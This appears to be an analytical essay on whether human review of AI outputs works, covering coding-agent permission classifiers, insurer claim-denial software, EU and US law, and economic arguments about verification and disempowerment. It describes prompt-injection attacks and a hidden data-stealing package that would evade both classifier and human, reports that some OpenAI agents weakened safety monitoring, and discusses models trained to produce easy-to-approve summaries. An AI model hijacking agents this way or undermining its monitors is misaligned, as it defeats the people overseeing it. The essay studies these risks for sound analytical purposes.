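Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a developer spends five seconds on each prompt, and an hour of the developer's time costs $100. Without the classifier, the prompts cost about $10,000 for each dangerous action they catch. With the classifier already running, they cost about $240,000 for each additional one they catch. A company might pay that to protect its customer database, but not files it can easily restore.

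People also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, rejecting about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a likely reason, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may just have been the fastest workers. Testers also had little to gain from reading another prompt carefully when nearly all were harmless, which is the same problem that leads to incentive collapse.

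The 13.6% detection rate may not hold for developers in general. Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents work for longer. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to worry about a deleted file. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. Anthropic also did not publish how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so we can't measure all the drawbacks of human review.

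These limits matter less when estimating what people add to the classifier. Even if developers working on their own projects caught three times as many of the commands the classifier missed, they would raise the combined detection rate by less than two percentage points. A specialist who investigates a few suspicious actions might do much better, but the experiment did not test this.

### Does auto mode prevent harm in real use?

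Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These users chose their own mode, so the difference could come from the work they were doing. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on production systems and checks each step by hand. If other users do the same, manual sessions will contain more severe harm simply because they include more of the dangerous work. The percentages also cover only flagged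 sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

Auto-mode users on Anthropic's team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests, but this figure has the same weakness. Fewer interruptions probably help, though the developers who adopt auto mode may already be the ones who use agents most.

The classifier is also meant to stop prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of the agent. The testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 such attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with no permission checks, the attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The test therefore shows mostly that the models are hard to hijack, and gives little evidence of how much protection the classifier adds.

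In a separate, harder test, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo kept some attacks secret from Anthropic for the second round, so the improvement did not come only from tuning the classifier to attacks Anthropic had already seen.

The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant prompts don't keep people safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running its tests, using a second package that secretly steals data. The command would look ordinary to both the classifier and a person.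 He prefers to protect people by keeping agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

### People reject plans more often than commands

Developers still supervise their agents in other ways. Before starting a large task, Claude Code can propose a plan for the user to approve. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission prompts. A plan is easier to judge than an isolated command because the developer knows what the software is supposed to do. However, developers may also reject a plan because they want a different design, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure how much better people are at finding errors in plans.

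Experienced users let the agent act without manual approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which predates auto mode, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns (the work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for new users.

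Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. The data fit that interpretation but don't show that the supervision is as good. Someone who has switched off the prompts can only object by interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions probably replace rejected prompts. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions can improve the work without catching anything dangerous.

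Agents also become harder to watch as they run for longer. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed. He once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. In such cases, people now check almost nothing but the finished work.

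The agent can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Like Waymo's remote assistance, this works only for problems the software recognises.

Some developers still approve actions by hand when they affect other people, but no longer do so for the rest. The Nuro engineer goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and a manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages.

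### Do agents make people worse at overseeing them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that to oversee an agent, a person has to stay attentive, follow what the agent is doing and know the work well enough to judge it. Current agents make this harder by producing more information than anyone can read, interrupting people's other work to ask for approval, and taking over the tasks that would have kept up their skills. On this view, the low detection rate in Anthropic's experiment results partly from how companies design agents, and a better design could raise it.

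They also describe a possible feedback loop. AI companies train models partly on signs of user approval, and a tired user may approve a confident, fluent summary without checking the work behind it. If training counts that approval as success, later models will produce more summaries that are easy to approve, and users will check even less. Each step is plausible, but the argument would be stronger with evidence that the whole loop occurs in deployed agents.

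Mitchell and colleagues propose that users record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, and that agents group related changes for a single review. Employers could plant errors, rotate reviewers, and have people regularly do the work without AI. They could also have different people oversee the agent and finish the task, so that the reviewer doesn't gain from a quick approval.

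One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while following a plan as it unfolds. Another objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require. They also argue that training on user preferences won't produce those advances, because users often prefer confident and agreeable answers that discourage checking.

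Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found support for the complaint about prompts when they interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

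But 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write files, delete files or gain extra privileges. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so developers may overestimate how carefully they check. The two groups worked in different conditions, though, and the survey respondents had their own files to protect.

Anthropic and its critics agree that people approve too many prompts without reading them, but disagree about whether to replace the person or improve what the person reviews. The most useful test would measure how many dangerous actions people catch when what they review is improved, especially actions that a classifier misses.

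Zhong and colleagues built one such design, a file system called YoloFS that holds all of the agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. At the end, the user gets a list of the files the agent changed, which is more informative than a series of commands. The user must still approve in advance any action that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents detected and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer user interactions than the standard arrangement and had the same success rate. The design makes review less tedious, but a busy developer could still accept the harmful changes in those three tasks.

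### Who reads the finished code?

With fewer prompts, developers rely more on reviewing finished code, and there is far more of it to review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. By October, when Anthropic published the filing for its stock-market listing, the figure was 90% (Ducellier, 2026, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*).

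In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If a colleague once needed an hour to review a day's code, that review would now take eight hours. Many staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own, but with the same rate of bugs, eight times as much code contains eight times as many bugs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint on development at the company.

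An AI reviewer now reads every proposed change at Anthropic before it joins the codebase. In a test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so the AI can catch some that human reviewers don't. But to decide whether to keep the human reviewers, Anthropic would need to know how many bugs they catch after the AI has reviewed a change. The AI reviewer may also fail when the AI it checks fails, either because the two share blind spots or because one interferes with the other. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

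Other programmers are using AI to review code. More than one in five code reviews on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, involves an agent, according to *Agentic Code Review*. A developer's essay, *the final bottleneck*, argues that a machine should review machine-written code before a person does. The essay also describes accepting less code as a simpler way to cope. One open-source project automatically closes pull requests from people who aren't already trusted.

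People can miss many defects even when they review the code. In the controlled experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people used an agent to write short Python programs. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five.

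Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although each group had only six or seven people. Defects are probably rarer and programs much longer in real work than in this experiment, so the detection rate could well be lower. An employer who expects reviewers to read eight times as much code also takes away the time that seems to help them find errors.

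A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Right after a task in which the automatic tests had exposed an error, participants fixed half of the hidden defects. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed only one of 11. The sample is small, but it suggests that a reviewer who works with a reliable agent would soon relax again after a failure.

Some developers have stopped reviewing code altogether. "Vibe coding" originally meant describing a program to an AI and using the result without reading the code, though Salerno and colleagues cite research in which people who worked this way still inspected and edited some of it. They also cite a finding that developers comment on and review pull requests written with AI less than purely human ones, and merge them faster. Reviewers may be paying less attention, or developers may be giving AI the simpler changes.

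Dropping review makes sense for a hobby program that nobody else uses, because a bug does little harm and the programmer can fix it later. Employers have reason to bring reviewers back where a bug can stop a business from operating. After failures that reportedly lost it 6.3 million orders, one company began requiring senior engineers to approve every AI-assisted production change by junior and mid-level staff. Senior engineers are expensive, but they probably catch more errors. The losses also showed the company how much an uncaught error could cost, which it may have underestimated when deciding how much review to pay for.

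## Human review required by law: insurance claims, the EU and Colorado

A company that loses millions of orders to a bug has its own reasons to bring reviewers back, but a health insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for a blood test usually saves the price of the test. Many US states therefore require one of the insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Such a law can ensure that a doctor signs the refusal, but it is harder to ensure that the doctor reads the file first.

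### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

More than a decade ago Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, built a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It compares claims with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness and flags the mismatches, and company doctors sign the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

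At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours, enough work to occupy about 75 doctors full time for the two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. A former executive who helped design the system said Cigna's lawyers had approved it. But Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who only rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law.

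PXDX is a matching program far cruder than current AI, but its use shows how little a legal duty to have a reviewer can achieve by itself. Although the doctors had the training and authority to overrule the software, they had almost no chance of noticing when they should.

### A reviewer who costs the insurer money

One of the 2022 denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose physician had ordered a $350 vitamin D test. The test found a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

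Few patients appeal. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. Rogin reported for PBS that customers across a wider range of insurers appealed about 0.2% of 49 million denials in 2021, though many of those denials were probably for clerical reasons that nobody would dispute.

In the break-even rule, L is the cost of an uncaught error, which can be negative for an insurer when the error is a wrongful denial. Suppose 5% of patients appeal a wrongly denied $350 claim and win, and each appeal costs $300 to handle. Leaving the error alone then costs the insurer $32.50 on average, while correcting it costs $350. Catching the error loses the insurer $317.50 even before it pays the reviewer, so review wouldn't pay at any error rate.

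A penalty could change that, but it would have to be large. If 10% of denials were wrong, a reviewer caught 60% of them, and each review took five minutes of a $150-an-hour doctor's time, the expected penalty per wrongful denial would have to exceed about $525. If regulators found only one wrongful denial in a hundred, the fine for each one they found would have to exceed $52,000.

The $350 only moves from the patient to the insurer, so it is not itself a loss to society. The social loss comes from the hours spent appealing, the unpaid bills, and the patients who skip a test next time because they expect to pay for it.

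Strict enforcement might help patients even if it led doctors to read few additional files. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the PXDX list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, about $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. An insurer that had to process each nerve test denial that way would save money by paying the claim instead. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the design of PXDX, said Cigna used to pay many small claims for this reason.

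Muney defends the system by arguing that cheap denials also stop payment for tests that patients don't need, which lowers the cost of health care for everyone. That is true when the denials are correct, but Cigna's doctors could not tell which ones were correct in 1.2 seconds each.

### What the courts and California have done

UnitedHealth, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The patients who sued, or their estates, allege that the insurer used the program to overrule doctors and stop paying for nursing-home care. UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage.

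No court has yet decided who is right. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, overrides state law. Two contract claims were allowed to proceed. UnitedHealth had promised in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the question is whether UnitedHealth kept that promise.

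The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over records that could show whether the human review was real. They cover how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended coverage, what its internal AI review board discussed, and whether its developers designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions. The health news site STAT had reported in 2023 that managers told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the length the program predicted, a target that would leave reviewers little room to disagree with it. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it adopted the program. This could mean that the program was too strict, or that the insurer had previously paid for care that patients didn't need.

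UnitedHealth must also identify the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In May the court reset the deadlines for expert evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. By August the two sides were arguing about premiums. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) describes one measure of damages as the amount customers overpaid for insurance. If the court accepts that measure, UnitedHealth could owe money even to members who never had a claim denied, because they had paid for reviews by doctors and not received them. That would give insurers a financial reason to keep real reviewers, though they could also respond by no longer promising that doctors decide.

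In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a class action against Cigna over PXDX go ahead on a similar argument, that the patients' plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary.

California has since made the promise compulsory for the insurers it regulates. Since January 2025, the state's Physicians Make Decisions Act has allowed only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. AI may help with the paperwork or approve claims, but it may not deny, delay or change care on medical grounds. These requirements are much more specific than a duty to have a doctor review the claim, and a doctor who denies care without opening the file plainly violates them. The act does not cover most large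 employers' plans or private Medicare plans, which federal law governs, though federal rules do require a doctor or similar professional to review medical denials in private Medicare plans.

There is little public evidence on whether reviews have become more thorough since 2023. California's regulators can inspect insurers' software, but the law doesn't make insurers publish how long their doctors spend on a denial or how often they overrule the software. The records that UnitedHealth must produce may show whether its own reviews have become more thorough.

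### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems in many fields, including those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit, or set prices for life and health insurance. The high-risk category apparently does not include private insurers' claims software.

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The deployer, such as an employer that uses the system, has a separate duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Breaking either duty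 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

This is human oversight in the broad sense, because nobody generally has to approve each output. An employer could meet the requirement with someone who watches a dashboard and can switch the system off. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. There, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can waive this in policing and border control. The results from Skitka's crews cast doubt on whether a second person adds much if both rely on the same screen. Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not achieve much either, since it only partly helped Skitka's students.

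The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. That year, the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, complains that nobody has explained how companies should comply or who the overseer should be. She adds that companies have been replacing experienced staff with AI and then rehiring some of them as contractors to supervise it.

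### How much human involvement counts?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, people can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result.

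The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a nominal reviewer. European regulators anticipated this, and their guidance requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

A Dutch appeal court took a similar view in 2023, in a case about drivers Uber had cut off for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the software's findings first, and a court in Amsterdam had accepted that account in 2021. The appeal court concluded that the employees' part in the decisions was not much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what they knew or were qualified to do.

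Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case involving the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only calculated scores, while banks decided on loans. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 still covers the score if a loan officer makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score.

The UK has loosened its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, companies can make most significant decisions using software alone. They must tell the people affected, let them object and contest the result, and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data, so a British insurer could not simply copy PXDX. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful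 human involvement", so adding a token reviewer should not change how a decision is classed. But companies now face fewer restrictions on automated decisions, so they have less reason to pay for a reviewer.

### Colorado makes the employer prove it

On November 19, 2026, Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on automated decisions, under a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law covers decisions about things such as jobs, housing and loans. The rules also apply to decisions about existing accounts, because they cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

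The duties apply when a system "materially influences" a decision, so an employer could try to avoid them by arguing that a recruiter made the decision. Rule 6.2, quoted in Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), puts the burden of proof on the employer. If a system produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person, and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision, the law presumes that the output materially influenced the decision.

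An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

- analysed substantial information other than the AI's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority and the expertise to carry out an independent review.

Evidence that the employer has decided against the AI's output also counts. Rule 6.3 gives the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but records of the review would probably rebut it. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut the presumption.

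If the AI influenced a rejection, the employer must send the applicant an explanation within 30 days. The applicant can then ask for a human review, which the employer must confirm within 10 days and finish within 45. AI "may not assist" in that review. The ban prevents the reviewer from copying a second AI's answer, but it may also make the review less accurate. In the Los Angeles court experiment, an AI that quoted the relevant passages made law students faster and more accurate.

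Under Colorado's rules, an employer can't avoid the law by adding a nominal reviewer, but it doesn't need a real one for every decision. Suppose an employer rejects 1,000 applicants. Paying someone $40 an hour to spend ten minutes on each file would cost about $6,700. If the AI decided instead and 5% of the applicants asked for a half-hour review, the reviews would cost $1,000. Sending the explanations would add some cost, but software can do most of that work. Many employers may therefore prefer to comply with the duties and drop the routine reviewer. Protection would then depend on which applicants ask for a review, as it does with insurance appeals.

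Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that also apply from January 1, 2027. An employer's system is exempt from these rules if there is meaningful human involvement in the decision. The law firm Littler explains that the person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Littler doubts that this is practical when AI ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs. Both states in effect offer employers less paperwork in exchange for real review, which benefits employers most where a person would have read the files anyway.

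The law also leaves gaps. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* exempts tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review, but a summary that leaves out a candidate's best work could sway a recruiter as much as a low score. Companies may also decline some requests for human review, apparently when a review would not be commercially reasonable. This would let them again consider the cost of the reviewer.

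Businesses have objected mainly to the cost and the timetable. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, told the state that real human review requires qualified staff, training, access to the original evidence, and systems to document it all. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least a year to prepare, and complained that the state had not estimated the cost of compliance. The complaints about the schedule are reasonable, but if a lender has to build everything AFSA lists from scratch, its earlier review was probably not very useful.

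Enforcement may be light at first. Only the attorney general can bring a case, companies get 60 days to fix a violation, and the office plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". A federal court has also suspended enforcement while it considers a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The suspension lasts until two weeks after the judge rules, according to Staney. National Law Review notes that many of xAI's objections concerned duties about discrimination that Colorado has since repealed.

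### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that, like these laws, require human oversight. He found that they rely on oversight that people mostly can't provide. Reviewers defer to algorithms when they shouldn't, overrule them when they shouldn't, and rarely make the combined decision better. Green thinks the policies do harm because they make it acceptable to adopt a flawed algorithm. The agency and the vendor can point to the reviewer as a safeguard, then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

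Green would reverse the order. Before using an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether the agency may go ahead. Driverless-car companies in California face a comparable burden when they apply for a permit.

Cigna fits his description well, although he was writing about governments. The doctors' signatures made the denials look like medical judgements.

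One reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason to have a person review decisions. Crootof and colleagues, who listed nine roles for the human in the loop, want lawmakers to state which role they intend and provide what it requires. Someone who explains a rejection to an applicant, for example, can do that job well without catching any errors. This is a good reason to keep some human contact, but it doesn't justify a review requirement whose stated purpose is to prevent wrong decisions.

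In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that reviewers are unreliable and proposes planning for it, as constitutions plan for unreliable politicians. He suggests that overseers should have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, sometimes decide in groups, and answer to courts. These measures are compatible with Green's, and Green would presumably want evidence that they work too.

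His proposal could also leave an agency using its old method for years while it tries to prove that oversight works. That old method may be an overworked official whose accuracy nobody has measured either. A fair rule would compare the new arrangement with the existing one, not with perfect oversight.

### Do official reviewers catch errors?

The evidence is more mixed than Green's argument suggests. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were about equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did little to stop the discrimination. The AI Act will require human overseers for both kinds of decision.

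In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw an algorithm's risk score before deciding on bail. The score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would generally have made them worse.

The most encouraging case comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova discovered that a software fault had caused the system to miscalculate some of the scores. Staff didn't know this, yet they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had other information, including what the caller had told them and the family's records. This fits the earlier finding that a reviewer's value depends on having information the machine lacks, and it supports Colorado's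 decision to ask what else the reviewer looked at.

### Testing whether the review is real

A regulator could test for rubber-stamping in three ways, using time records, overturn rates and planted errors.

Time records are the easiest evidence to get, since many companies already have them. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared. A time of 1.2 seconds proves that nobody read the file, but a time of five minutes is inconclusive. Once regulators start checking times, staff can leave files open while they do something else. In *Making review rights usable*, a comment on Colorado's draft, Contestability asks for records of what reviewers considered. Those are harder to fake, though a reviewer can open a document without thinking about it.

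Overturn rates show how often the reviewer disagrees with the machine. In Poland, where software sorted unemployed people into groups that determined what help they got, the digital-rights group Panoptykon found that job-centre staff changed the result in only 0.58% of cases. Given how crude the software was, the staff were probably rubber-stamping its results, but a careful reviewer of an excellent system would have the same overturn rate. The table uses the reviewer from the break-even example, who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 0.5% of correct outputs.

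| AI error rate | Share of outputs the reviewer overrides | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | 93% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 0.56% | 11% |

Colorado's rule counts disagreement with the AI as evidence of real review, which becomes a problem as AI improves. Honest reviewers will disagree with the AI less often, and a larger share of their disagreements will be mistakes. An employer who wants a good record might even encourage recruiters to overrule the AI now and then.

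Reversals on appeal have a different weakness as evidence, because patients appeal few denials, and presumably the ones they have the best chance of winning. KFF, a health-policy organisation, found that private Medicare plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the denials of advance approval that patients appealed in 2023, but patients appealed only 11.7% of those denials. So the plans reversed about 10% of all denials, and nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong. Sending a random sample of denials to outside doctors would give a better estimate of how many are wrong.

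A regulator could measure the detection rate directly by planting errors, as airports do with the sentinel tasks they give luggage screeners. It could have an insurer's software flag 100 plainly valid claims for denial and count how many the doctors approve. A department that catches 60% of errors would probably approve between 50 and 70 of them. One that catches 14%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, would probably approve between 7 and 21. So 100 cases are enough to tell a working review department from a nominal one, though judging an individual reviewer takes many more. Cigna's doctors denied about 150,000 claims a month through PXDX, so 100 more cases would have added little to their work.

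The insurer would have to keep the test secret from its doctors and pay any valid claim they missed. Hiring is harder to test, because experts often disagree about which candidate is best. A regulator could still plant clear mistakes, such as a low score for an applicant whose degree the software failed to read.

None of the evidence that Colorado lists would show whether reviewers catch errors. An employer can show that a recruiter had enough time, authority, expertise and information, but the recruiter may still make the decision worse. The rules could ensure that reviewers pay attention, which would be a large improvement on spending 1.2 seconds per case. Colorado would have to ask employers for test results as well as records to find out whether those reviewers also improve the decisions.

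## The argument applied to the whole economy, and the replies

Some researchers claim that human oversight will fail across the whole economy, even if nobody intends it to. One version of the argument, from economics, is about the cost of checking work, and another, from AI safety research, is about why economies and governments serve people at all.

### Cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task in the economy. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The cost to automate a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify a task, which means having a person check the result, depends on human time:

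cost to verify = wage × time until an error shows / experience

A bug that stops a program from running shows up in milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years to detect, and whoever approved it remains responsible throughout. Experience reduces the risk because an expert can often recognise a bad result before it does damage.

In the model, AI does a task once using it costs less than paying a person. People can afford to check the task if checking it costs less than the checking budget. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a person minus the share that people can afford to check. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions.

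Suppose AI can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 50%, but only 30% of tasks are in both groups. The measurability gap is then 10 percentage points and the verifiable share is 30%, so half of what the AI does goes unchecked. The gap understates the problem because the 50% includes tasks that people could check but AI can't do. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this, yet they use the gap in their equation for how far AI drifts from what people want. If AI could do half of all tasks and people could check only the other half, people could check none of the AI's work, but the gap would be zero and the equation would predict no drift.

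Catalini and colleagues call the human-in-the-loop arrangement unstable because AI takes over the entry-level work from which juniors used to learn, so fewer people become experts. The remaining experts produce training data whenever they correct an AI, which helps developers replace them. They call this the "codifier's curse". Firms that don't pay for the harm they cause can also profit from using AI without checking it. Catalini and colleagues fear a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars but much of it isn't what people wanted.

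### What the model proves and what it assumes

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| With enough computing power, AI can do every task cheaply | Follows from the assumed cost formula |
| People do less routine work as AI does more | Assumed |
| Less practice means less expertise and costlier checking | Derived from that assumption |
| Experts' corrections speed up their own replacement | Assumed, and left outside the core model |
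| Firms that face no liability check as little as possible | Derived from a simplified model of the firm |
| An AI checker shares the blind spots of the AI it checks | Assumed |

In the core model, people gain experience from routine work and simulated practice, and it fades at a constant rate. If they spend 80% less time on both, their experience eventually falls by 80%, and checking costs five times as much. But the formula leaves out anything people learn from checking. The fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues improved with practice, so reviewers presumably learn something on the job, even if less than they would by doing the work themselves.

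The earlier result, that losing juniors makes checking more expensive, also requires experts' pay to rise more slowly than their experience. In one extension, Catalini and colleagues assume that pay rises faster than experience, which makes the most experienced people the most expensive checkers. Taken literally, this assumption reverses the result, because a less experienced workforce would check more cheaply.

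There is some evidence that employers are hiring fewer juniors. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, who found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace work, and held up where they use it to assist with work. A shortage of experts would take years to appear, though, and employers might start training people again once experts became expensive.

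The claim that unchecked AI is profitable is another way of saying that firms bear less of the loss from harm than society does. In the simplified model, a firm minimises its spending on checks plus the liability it expects for harm, so without liability it spends as little as it can on checks. This calculation leaves out revenue. Elsewhere in the model, only verified AI work counts as useful output, so a firm whose customers recognised and paid for checked work would keep checking even if nobody could sue it. Catalini and colleagues reply that buyers often can't tell checked work from unchecked work, which lets careless firms undercut careful ones.

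Part of the conclusion comes from a definition. Once software can perform a check, such as running a test on a program, Catalini and colleagues count that check as execution instead of verification. Verification is then by definition work that only people can do, so human time limits it.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served people partly because they depended on them. Firms need workers and customers. In the US, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy and workers receive about 60% of national income. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI took over these roles, people would lose much of their bargaining power, even if no AI seized control and every system did what its owner asked.

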